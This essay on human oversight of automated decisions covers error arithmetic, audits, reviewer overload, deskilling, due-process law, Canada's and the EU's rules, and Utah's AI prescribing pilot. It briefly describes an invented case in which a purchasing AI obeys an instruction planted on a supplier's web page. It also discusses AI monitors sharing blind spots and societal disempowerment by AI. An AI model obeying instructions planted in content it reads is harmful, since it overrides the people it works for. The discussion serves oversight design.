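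A person who checks every decision before it takes effect can leave more errors than review on appeal, because she also makes mistakes of her own. Suppose 2 per cent of a million decisions are wrongful refusals, and the checker catches 30 per cent of those but wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of the correct outputs. She removes 6,000 of the 20,000 errors and adds 4,900, so 18,900 remain. If instead 2,400 of the people wrongly refused appeal and 1,920 win, 18,080 errors remain. The checker corrects about three times as many of the machine's errors as the appeals do, but she would have to catch about 34 per cent of them to match the appeals' final total.

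The difference in labour is much larger. At five minutes each, checking every case takes about 83,300 hours. If 1,800 rightly refused people also appeal and each review takes an hour, reviewing all the appeals takes 4,200 hours.

| | Prior human decision | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left if 12% of wronged people appeal | 18,900 | 18,080 |
| Hours of work | 83,300 | 4,200 |
| Errors left if 50% appeal | 18,900 | 12,000 |
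| Hours of work | 83,300 | 11,800 |
| Time per case at ten times the volume, with the staff from the 12% case | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

Raising the appeal rate from 12 to 50 per cent removes about 6,000 errors and takes 7,600 extra hours. An institution that has chosen review on request would therefore benefit from spending money on clear notices and an easy appeal form.

The totals count all errors as equally bad, which few people would accept. If all million decisions are refusals, as when a platform sends its analysts only the suspensions, the checker's 4,900 mistakes are all wrongful grants. She leaves 14,000 people wrongly refused, and the appeals leave 18,080. Anyone who thinks a wrongful grant is less than about 83 per cent as bad as a wrongful refusal should prefer her review, if enough staff hours are available. The 6,000 people she cleared also never lost anything, whereas the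 1,920 successful appellants had to wait. At a 50 per cent appeal rate, though, review on request leaves fewer people wrongly refused and fewer errors in total.

Review on request also leaves the machine's wrongful grants in place. Checking approvals beforehand could catch some of them, but it may multiply the work, since most systems approve far more cases than they refuse. The appeal reviewer can also add wrongful grants by giving in to people the machine rightly refused. If a tenth of the 1,800 won their appeals, that would add 180 errors, too few to change the comparison.

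Checking every decision is harder to justify when the machine is more accurate. If wrongful refusals fall from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the machine alone makes 5,000 errors. The same checker catches 1,500 of them but introduces about 4,975 new ones, leaving 8,475, more than if nobody checked. Checking would reduce errors only if she wrongly changed fewer than about one in 660 correct outputs.

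### One fault, thousands of errors

The formulas count errors as if each had its own cause. That is roughly true of a hundred analysts, who misread different files for different reasons, but one model makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an invented case in which a purchasing program reads a supplier's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The program follows the instruction and pays 20 per cent above the market price forty times before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

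Repetition also makes the fault easier to find. Suppose half of the 20,000 wrongful refusals come from a single fault, such as the GPS error at tower blocks, and arrive evenly over the year. At a 12 per cent appeal rate, a hundred people a month will complain about the same thing. An engineer who fixes the fault after the first month prevents about 9,200 errors. By comparison, checking every case caught 6,000 errors, and deciding the appeals one by one corrected 1,920.

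So an appeal can be worth more as a signal than as a remedy, but only if somebody acts on it, which Australia's welfare department did not do. Appeals are a poor signal when people affected by a fault seldom complain. If only 1 per cent of them appealed, the engineer would see about eight of their appeals a month among some 250 others.

Random audits do not depend on complaints. The tower-block fault affects 1 per cent of all decisions in this example, so a random sample of 300 files has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. The sample can stay at 300 when the volume grows tenfold, because the chance depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. The auditor must still recognise the error, and for an uncontested suspension she may have to telephone the courier to learn what the trace left out.

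An audit can also run for years without improving decisions. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, staff lawyers checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, compared checked and unchecked cases among nearly 600,000 and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They attributed this to the programme's second purpose, measuring the board's accuracy. An office that reports the share of drafts without errors looks better when its checkers find fewer. The companion study *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* describes three federal agencies that struggled for years to balance the number of decisions against their quality, and were often unclear about the purpose of their checks.

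The board's decisions came from many human judges, so correcting one judge's draft did not improve the next judge's decisions. A correction to a shared model would reach every later case, so auditing a machine could achieve more. But a platform that publishes its own accuracy figures would have the same reason as the board to avoid looking for errors. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, from ACUS, the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, recommends combining random samples with peer review and targeted checks, reporting recurring problems to policymakers, and periodically testing whether the checks work.

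### When cases outgrow the staff

If the volume rises to ten million decisions while the staff stays the same, the people who must approve every case have 30 seconds for each instead of five minutes. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes this as a gap between two rates, *G*, at which decisions arrive for approval, and *H*, at which a person can properly verify them. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can engage with each case. As *G* rises above *H*, she has less attention for each one, and when *G* is far greater, she approves on the basis of proxy signals, such as whether the file looks complete. Her approval is still required, but the requirement no longer affects which decisions go through.

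Appeals also multiply by ten, to 42,000, but the reviewers still have only 4,200 hours to hear them. They can cut each hearing from an hour to six minutes and correct fewer errors, or keep the hour and let a queue form. With the longer hearings, 37,800 appeals would be waiting at the end of the first year, which is nine years' work.

Delay tends to affect the two forms differently because different people bear it. When an analyst must approve each suspension beforehand, couriers suspected of theft keep working until she decides, and the platform pays for the missing meals, so its managers will press her to go faster. When the suspension comes first, the courier loses income during a slow appeal and the platform loses little, so managers can tolerate the queue. As the number of decisions grows, prior approval of suspensions is therefore likely to become rubber-stamping, and reviews on appeal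 are likely to come late. But people who apply for benefits or medical treatment bear the delay under both forms.

An increase much smaller than tenfold also creates a queue. If appeals exceed capacity by only 10 per cent, the backlog after one year is 420 cases and a new appellant waits about five weeks. For Marek that would mean 26 working days and €2,080. After two years at the same rate, the wait is ten weeks.

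A team that can handle the average number of cases may still receive too many in some periods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) measured how many cases an automated fraud policy would pass to people. On one dataset, the policy sent them 46 per cent of events on average, but more than half in 41 per cent of the periods tested. In those periods, a team able to handle half of all events would have received more than it could handle. The calculation leaves out shifts and queues, so it doesn't show how long anyone would have waited.

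Human review can grow on this scale. American veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits can file a supplemental claim with new evidence. According to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, these claims rose from 50,102 in the 2019 fiscal year to 685,669 in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because the route opened partway through fiscal 2019 and a 2022 law on toxic exposure brought in millions of new claims. Over the same period, the Board of Veterans' Appeals missed its targets for speed. CCK Law also reports that about half of the supplemental claims won at least partial relief, so turning people away to shorten the queue would have left many errors in place.

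*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting how much material enters review, so that it never exceeds what people can examine. Under such a limit, a platform could issue only as many suspensions in a week as its analysts could properly decide. The argument is strongest where outsiders can produce submissions with little effort, which may be becoming true of appeals. With a chatbot, an honest courier or a thief can write a persuasive appeal in a minute. But a cap on appeals would also shut out people with good cases, so the limit should apply to the machine's decisions instead.

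An institution could instead save prior approval for the decisions where a mistake does most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a formula for this, also illustrative. Let *c* be the cost of checking one action, *h* the expected harm from leaving one unchecked, and *x* the share left unchecked. The average cost of an action is then

*c*(1 − *x*) + *hx*(1 + *βx*),

where *β* measures how far errors spread when other actions also go unchecked. With *β* at 1.5 and the harm at 30 per cent of the cost of a check, the cheapest arrangement leaves 78 per cent of actions unchecked. If the harm is 80 per cent of that cost, it leaves only 8 per cent, and once the harm exceeds the cost, people should check everything.

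The formula's result depends heavily on whose harm *h* includes. Marek's lost earnings barely affect his platform's accounts, so a platform minimising its own costs would leave far more suspensions unchecked than a regulator who counted his losses. The formula also assumes that a check always works, but when each check lasts only 30 seconds, the institution pays for it and most of the harm still occurs.

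### Letting AI do the reviewing

An institution with ten million decisions and too few staff may hand the reviewing to a second AI system, which can read every file in full and does not tire. The institution can also add computers to keep the time per case constant as the volume grows.

How much a second system corrects depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose it catches 60 per cent of ordinary errors but works from the same GPS traces. In the example where half of the 20,000 wrongful refusals come from the tower blocks, it catches 6,000 of the other errors and none from the towers. Its overall catch rate is 30 per cent, the same as the human checker's, but a test that reported only that rate would not show that the 14,000 remaining errors include all 10,000 from the towers.

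Using AI to choose which cases people see creates a similar difficulty, which *Flow-by-Flow* presents as a dilemma. An AI system that judges the content may make the kind of mistake the review was meant to catch, but having people judge it uses up the time the filter was meant to save. A filter can still help when its mistakes differ from the first system's, but somebody has to audit the cases it screens out. Adding a third system to watch the second doesn't solve the problem, because the third would need checking too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore calls for at least one check against an independent source in any such chain. For Marek's suspension, that could be a call to the customer.

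In the EU, an AI system cannot replace the reviewer where Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees human intervention, or decide complaints under the Digital Services Act on its own. It can sort and summarise appeals, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will not know what it omitted. For example, a summary might reduce Marek's photograph to "courier disputes location".

AI would be more useful after a person has found a mistake. Once a reviewer has cleared Marek, software could search the year's suspensions for the same address and the same 150-metre shift. It would find the two couriers who left for a competitor without appealing, and an employee could reopen their accounts in a few minutes.

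### Reviewers who no longer decide

The model treats the catch rate *d* and the success rate *s* as fixed, but people who stop doing a job may get worse at it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes this loss of skill in what it calls oversight saturation. After automation bias and fatigue set in, reviewers may disengage and eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the system's output, and the decline can go unnoticed until something fails.

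The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues, who looked only at examinations done without the system in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors who did these examinations had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

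If exposure to the system caused the fall, experienced specialists lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. The study can't establish the cause, because it was observational and the two groups of patients differed. One difference strengthens the finding, since the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. More seriously, the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients had an examination without AI. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

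A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before and 27.2 per cent after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the system and was 36.3 per cent after the system was removed. After adjustment for the mix of patients, neither group's final share differed significantly from its initial share, although three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

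The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided detection fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady, a result the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians, the Polish one. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is thin and concerns doctors who continued to examine patients every day.

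An institution that relies on review on request may face a more basic shortage, because it no longer employs many people who can decide cases. At 1,600 working hours a year, checking a million cases takes 52 people, while hearing 4,200 appeals takes three. If a court ordered the institution to stop using the machine, people would have to decide every case from scratch, which takes longer than approving an output. At 15 minutes a case, that would take 156 people. New hires would need training, and the three reviewers who knew the work would still have appeals to hear. Michigan's unemployment agency put itself in a similar position when it introduced MIDAS and dismissed nearly all its fraud investigators.

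Requiring a human decision before each act keeps more people employed, which is an advantage even when they catch few errors, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay capable of deciding cases. Fifty-two people who have clicked "approve" every 30 seconds for five years may know little more about deciding a case than new recruits would.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this worry from single institutions to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. An official can question an order, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. As AI becomes cheaper than human work, that dependence weakens, and people could lose their influence without any AI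 system trying to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. In their view, people who expect a task to be automated have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it, so the skill can start to disappear before automation arrives. They also argue that officials may find AI decisions too complex to review without more AI. They favour laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these laws to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more an oversight rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it or lobbying against it. The weakening of California's SB 947 between June and September 2026 fits that prediction, although an ordinary dispute over business costs would explain it just as well.

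The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself. People are often selfish or incompetent, and AI that reliably served human interests might decide better. Because the process would be slow, people could watch it develop and respond with AI's help. The essay argues that the heads of governments and AI companies would be unlikely to lose power if their systems were truthful and did what these leaders wanted, and that a few people ending up with most of the power is far more likely. That would be little comfort to a courier trying to recover his account, since the platform's owners could keep full control of a system that nobody else could challenge.

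Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave resistance out of their scenario, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička thinks people would organise, and that the conflict could slow the trend, reverse it or turn it in an unexpected direction. The history of automated decisions gives him some support. Drivers' complaints led to Uber's fine, and lawsuits and press reports helped to end Michigan's computer-only fraud findings. But the fine came six years after the complaint, and each correction needed people outside the institution who could still work out what the right decision would have been.

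Whether a slow response would be enough depends on what people can still change when it comes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as disempowered if they permanently lose every realistic means of revising the arrangement, but not if they delegate decisions or depend on machines for a time. By that standard, neither a million automated refusals nor a reviewer's weakened skills amounts to disempowerment. But an institution that can no longer decide a case without its machine has lost one of those means, at least until it has trained new staff.

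It could keep that ability by having people decide a random share of cases without seeing the machine's answer. At 5 per cent of a million decisions and 15 minutes each, this would take 12,500 hours, or about eight full-time staff. Comparing their decisions with the machine's would also provide a continuous audit. The share needed is unknown, but 5 per cent may be too little practice to keep a skill, since the Polish doctors were still doing some examinations unaided when their detection rate fell.

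## Which harms can a later review undo, and how do laws sort decisions?

An institution that cannot have a person decide every case beforehand could do so only for losses that a later review cannot undo. For more than fifty years, American courts have been deciding which losses those are. The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats welfare and disability benefits as a kind of property. Someone who loses them is entitled to a hearing, and the dispute is about whether it must come before the payments stop.

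### Two benefit cases

The leading case for a prior hearing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), brought by New York welfare recipients who had lost their aid or were about to. People already took part in these decisions before the city stopped any payments. A caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree to end the aid. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. The full hearing, with witnesses, came only after the payments had stopped, and recipients who won received the payments they had missed.

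The court held that this was not enough, because recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue their case on paper. Welfare paid for food and housing, so a person wrongly cut off might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Looking for food and rent money would also leave him less able to pursue an appeal. The court accepted that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but gave more weight to the recipients' need. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe.

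Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. These benefits do not depend on need, so a recipient might have savings or a working spouse. Recipients could also apply for other public assistance. The main question was medical, and an official can judge X-rays and doctors' reports on paper more easily than a welfare recipient's honesty. The majority ruled this way even though people waited more than a year to get a hearing and a decision.

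*Mathews* offers little support for letting a machine decide first, because a physician and a trained evaluator examined each disability case before the payments stopped. The agency also told the recipient its provisional view, summarised the evidence and let him reply in writing. Marek's platform gave him none of this before it locked his account. He could not have relied on either ruling, though, because the constitutional guarantee binds governments and not private companies.

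### The three factors and an automated cut

In *Mathews* the court weighed three factors. They were the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful loss and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. The court gave no formula, but its comparison is easy to write as one. Let *p* be the share of cut-offs that are wrong under the existing procedure and *p′* the share that would be wrong with the safeguard. Let *H* be the harm of a wrongful cut-off and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth having if

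(*p* − *p′*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a welfare office's computer compares claims with wage records and stops the payments of 1,000 people who each receive $200 a week. One hundred of them are entitled to the money, and a later review would restore it after 20 weeks with back pay. The office could instead telephone everyone before stopping any payments, which would take two weeks and identify 80 of the 100 people who are entitled. The calls would cost $40 each, or $40,000, and the 900 ineligible people would receive $360,000 during those two weeks. The office would therefore spend $400,000, or $5,000 for each of the 80 people whose payments it avoided stopping by mistake.

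Whether that is too much depends on how 20 weeks without the money affects people. A recipient with savings gets her $4,000 back and has lost little more than the interest, while one who is evicted has probably lost more than $5,000. This is roughly why the two rulings differ.

The error rate matters just as much. If 700 of the 1,000 cut-offs were wrong, about the share of errors Michigan eventually found in its uncontested fraud decisions, and the calls still caught four in five, the cost would fall to about $290 per person spared. An office that has not tested its program does not know which figure applies, and a single claimant can hardly find out. Learning why the program makes errors may cost far more than one person's benefit, although the answer would help everyone the program affects.

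In *Mathews*, the two sides quoted reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which decisions they counted. The majority gave these figures limited weight and pointed out that the rate for all denials was 12.2 per cent. But even that figure included only errors that somebody had contested.

The telephone calls lower the error rate only because they bring in new evidence, such as a payslip showing that a recipient stopped work in March.

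### What the test leaves out

If a hearing would not change the result, *p* equals *p′* and the hearing has no value under the formula. Many people think someone about to lose her income is owed a chance to answer even if she has no good answer. In *Goldberg* the court had linked welfare to the country's commitment to human dignity, but dignity is not one of the three *Mathews* factors. Soon after the *Mathews* ruling, Jerry Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* criticised the test for focusing on technique and neglecting the values that due process is supposed to serve.

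The majority warned that hearings also cost money, and that the cost of protecting people who are probably ineligible may come out of the budget for those who are entitled. This argument is serious when the budget is fixed, but it assumes the first decision is usually right.

The test can also undervalue what happens during the wait. The majority reasoned about the typical disability recipient, who had other possible sources of support. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge himself had reportedly lost the family's home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed with his wife and children.

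Conditions have also changed since the 1970s. In *Adaptable Due Process*, Jason Parkin argues that the old balance may need to be reweighed because welfare agencies now cut people off through automated decisions that are hard to challenge, and cuts to legal aid have left few recipients with a lawyer. Work requirements make a challenge harder still, since a recipient may have to miss a shift to attend her hearing.

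### What a successful review can restore

A review can almost fully repair a delay in paying money that the person did not need at the time. At 5 per cent a year, two weeks' interest on Marek's €212 is about 40 cents.

The harm from losing income is harder to undo if the person lives on it. In July 1983 Cynthia McCahey, a mother of three in New York, found that a debt collector had frozen her bank account, although it held only welfare payments that the law protected from seizure. According to *Adaptable Due Process*, it took her four and a half months to get the account back. The money was intact, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent and utility bills and had cut back on food and clothing for the family.

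A later review cannot restore lost time. A patient who wins an appeal gets the scan, but her tumour may have grown since her doctor first asked for it. If police hold a man for two nights because of a false facial recognition match, he can win compensation but cannot get that time back. When a decision kills someone, as it can with the weapons that states have argued over at the UN, a review can help only other people.

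A harm can become harder to undo the longer a person waits for a review. Nine days without work cost Marek €720, which the platform could repay. After three months he might have lost his flat. A review within two days would make the suspension much less harmful, and so would an advance on his earnings. Legislators can make some decisions safer to automate by shortening the wait or supporting people during it.

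The effect of an account suspension also depends on the person. A student who delivers meals for pocket money and a father who pays the rent from the same work may receive identical notices. A law that classifies suspensions as reversible will be right about the student, as the *Mathews* majority was right about disability recipients with savings, but it may be wrong about the father.

### Appeals that stop the decision

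Suspensive effect, which puts a decision on hold during an appeal, prevents much of the harm of waiting. In a footnote to *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a state that kept paying benefits until the full hearing would not need to hold an earlier one. For everyone who appeals, the review then works like a prior human decision, because their benefits cannot stop until a person has ruled. Those who do not appeal still lose their benefits on the first decision.

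People have to receive the notice early enough to answer it before the decision takes effect. If New York gives a week's notice, it pays an extra week of benefits to everyone it proposes to cut off, including those who never object. An appeal that suspends a decision in law but not in practice does not help either, as when Michigan took tax refunds from people whose protests it had not yet decided.

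Suspensive effect also gives people with a bad case a reason to appeal. The *Mathews* majority expected that most recipients would use every available hearing if their payments continued in the meantime. Shavell's model shows why. In the earlier example, a thief did not appeal because an appeal cost €100 and was worth only €50 to him. If his account stays open during a nine-day review and he earns €80 a day, the appeal is worth €770 (€50 plus €720 in earnings). Every thief would then appeal, the queue would grow, and the longer wait would make appealing even more attractive. With these figures, the platform could deter him only by deciding within about five working hours, assuming an eight-hour day.

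The platform could limit the harm without locking Marek's account by letting him keep working but requiring customers to confirm each delivery with a code. This would protect their orders and produce better evidence than his GPS trace. Letting a driver keep working would not be acceptable if he were accused of assaulting a passenger. American law has long allowed officials to act first and hold the hearing later when the public is in danger, for example by seizing food that is unfit to eat.

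Someone who is refused a new benefit gains nothing from suspensive effect, because there is no payment to continue. She would need a provisional grant, under which the office pays her until it decides the appeal. If she lost, the office would probably find it hard to recover the money.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sorts its systems in advance, partly by how easily people can recover from their effects. The table gives the main rules in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The secretariat proposed changes to the directive in November 2024.

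| Level | Usual effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board |

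The directive also covers systems that only assist an official who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having a person make the final decision, as companies have tried to do under Article 22 of the GDPR. Departments must also test their systems for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. The directive requires a prior human decision in the most serious cases, and provides for later challenges and oversight of the system in all cases.

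A department works out the level itself by completing the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures that reduce it. If the department does well enough on the questions about those measures, its risk score is cut by 15 per cent. Level III begins just above 50 per cent, so a system that scores 58 per cent would need a person to make its decisions, but the deduction would bring it down to Level II, where it could make them without one.

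Some of those measures, such as better data, may well reduce the number of mistakes, but they do not make a given mistake easier to reverse. If a family wrongly loses its home, the loss is just as permanent whether the score was 49 or 58 per cent. Departments must publish their final results, so outsiders can at least dispute the score. A safer rule would let good answers reduce the other requirements but keep the human decision wherever the harm is hard to undo.

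### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by what organisations use them for. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and decisions to end work contracts. For most of these, the act requires human oversight but not a human decision in every case. Organisations using such a system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under this duty alone, Marek's platform might need only a supervisor who watched the suspensions and could stop them, but the Platform Work Directive would still require a person to decide each one.

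Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, and these are the authorities most likely to detain someone because of a match.

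Two checks are much better than one only if the checkers make different mistakes. If each misses 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. If both look at the same blurred photograph and trust the same machine, the combined figure could be close to 30 per cent. A second check also means that more correct identifications are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true matches, the two together reject almost 10 per cent, which is reasonable when a false match can put an innocent person in a cell.

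The act combines earlier and later checks when police use such a system on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect. They must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative one whose decision is binding and can be reviewed by a court. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the data. Deletion repairs much of the harm of a wrongful search but cannot undo an arrest. The act also forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

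None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates come under the act only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged older system without ever having to meet the oversight duty.

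The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets a person ask, after a decision that significantly affects her, what part a high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions that people make with a system's help, which often fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If Marek's analyst examined his file properly but misread the map, he could ask for her reasons, though Article 86 would not entitle him to a second decision.

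Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not mention it. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. That would leave Article 86 with little effect until then.

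### Machines that may approve but not refuse

Laws can also sort decisions by their result. California, for example, lets an insurer's program approve treatments but reserves refusals for clinicians. This lets staff spend their time on the decisions that applicants would want to contest. If a program approves 9,000 of 10,000 requests, staff have only 1,000 to read, and the 9,000 get an answer in seconds.

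If 1 per cent of the approvals are wrong, though, 90 people receive something they should not have. Such a rule suits decisions where a wrongful grant does little harm or is easy to reverse. A library that gives a card to someone from the next town can cancel it. But a welfare office will struggle to recover money that a recipient has spent, and an insurer cannot undo an unnecessary operation.

An approval can also injure the person who asked for it. In December 2025 Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system compares a patient's information with rules that clinicians wrote and regulators approved, according to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*. If the patient meets the rules, the system can renew the drug without a doctor's review. It sends other cases back to people.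 A patient who wants her usual tablets will welcome a quick approval, even if a new condition has made them dangerous for her.

Utah therefore restricted what the machine could approve. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that 190 drugs are eligible and that painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs are among those excluded. A human doctor must also have written the first prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also bars the AI from changing a treatment plan. So a person has already made the hardest decision, which is whether the patient should take the drug.

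A rule that lets a machine approve requests but not refuse them can also bias the people who review the rest. A clinician who sees only requests the machine did not approve knows that each one has already raised suspicion. The institution could mix some approved requests into her pile without marking them. She would then have to judge each file on its merits, and she would also catch some wrongful approvals.

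### Moving from one form to another

Rules like Canada's assign a system one form of human involvement, which stays the same until somebody reassesses the system. Utah lets the form change as a system is used more. Its Doctronic pilot was designed in phases, and in the later ones the AI decides by itself. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber on prescriptions from those phases, and that the company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for any problems. Patients will have somebody to hold responsible, but the doctor on the label may never have seen the case, as in the moral crumple zones that Elish described.

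Suppose a state went further and let a company's AI issue first prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review each decision after the fact, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

Such a scheme would start with a prior human decision and end with oversight of the system. In the middle stage, a physician would review every case afterwards without waiting for a complaint. This avoids the main weakness of review on request, which is that the patient has to notice the mistake. If the physician reads the file the same evening, she may be able to stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. After a month, she could only limit the damage. The middle stage therefore needs a deadline for each review.

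Acne cream is a sensible treatment to try this with. Most mistakes would cause irritation that ends when the patient stops using the cream. Some would be more serious, because certain acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy and a spot that looks like acne may be something else.

Physicians can learn little about such rare mistakes from 100 patients. If they find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If they find none in 500 patients, that upper limit falls to 0.6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the first 100 cases and a 39 per cent chance in the first 500.

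The record that permits the first step should therefore include how well the AI performed as well as how many patients it treated. The obvious measure is how often the physician agreed with it, and Drug Topics predicts that such agreement rates will influence permanent rules on AI renewals in Utah. But high agreement may only reflect automation bias, so physicians should write some prescriptions before seeing the AI's choice, and the service should plant errors in some of the cases they check. The record should also include patients' results. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so a busy service could pass its 100th patient before anyone knew whether the first had improved.

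Before taking the second step, which replaces review of every case with review of a sample, the regulator should know how quickly the sample would reveal a new fault. Suppose the service writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and a fault makes 1 per cent of them wrong. If physicians check 30 a week, they have about a one in four chance each week of seeing an affected case. They would need ten weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and by then about 100 patients would have received a bad prescription. If they checked 300 a week, they would have the same chance within the first week, after about ten bad prescriptions. Patients outside the sample should still be able to ask for a physician, because otherwise nobody will review their cases.

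The rules for returning to prior approval should be fixed in advance, because a company that has cut its reviewing staff will be reluctant to rehire them. A single serious injury should bring back prior approval for similar patients during the investigation. For less serious failures, the regulator could set the trigger at, say, three or more significant errors in a weekly sample of 300. If the true error rate were 0.2 per cent, chance alone would trigger the rule about once a year. If the rate rose to 2 per cent, there would be a 94 per cent chance of triggering it in the first week.

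The company must keep enough physicians available to resume approving every prescription, or stop issuing prescriptions until it does. A physician should also approve the next 100 prescriptions before they take effect whenever the system changes. If the company replaces its model or adds a stronger drug to the list, the record of the first 500 patients no longer describes what the service does.
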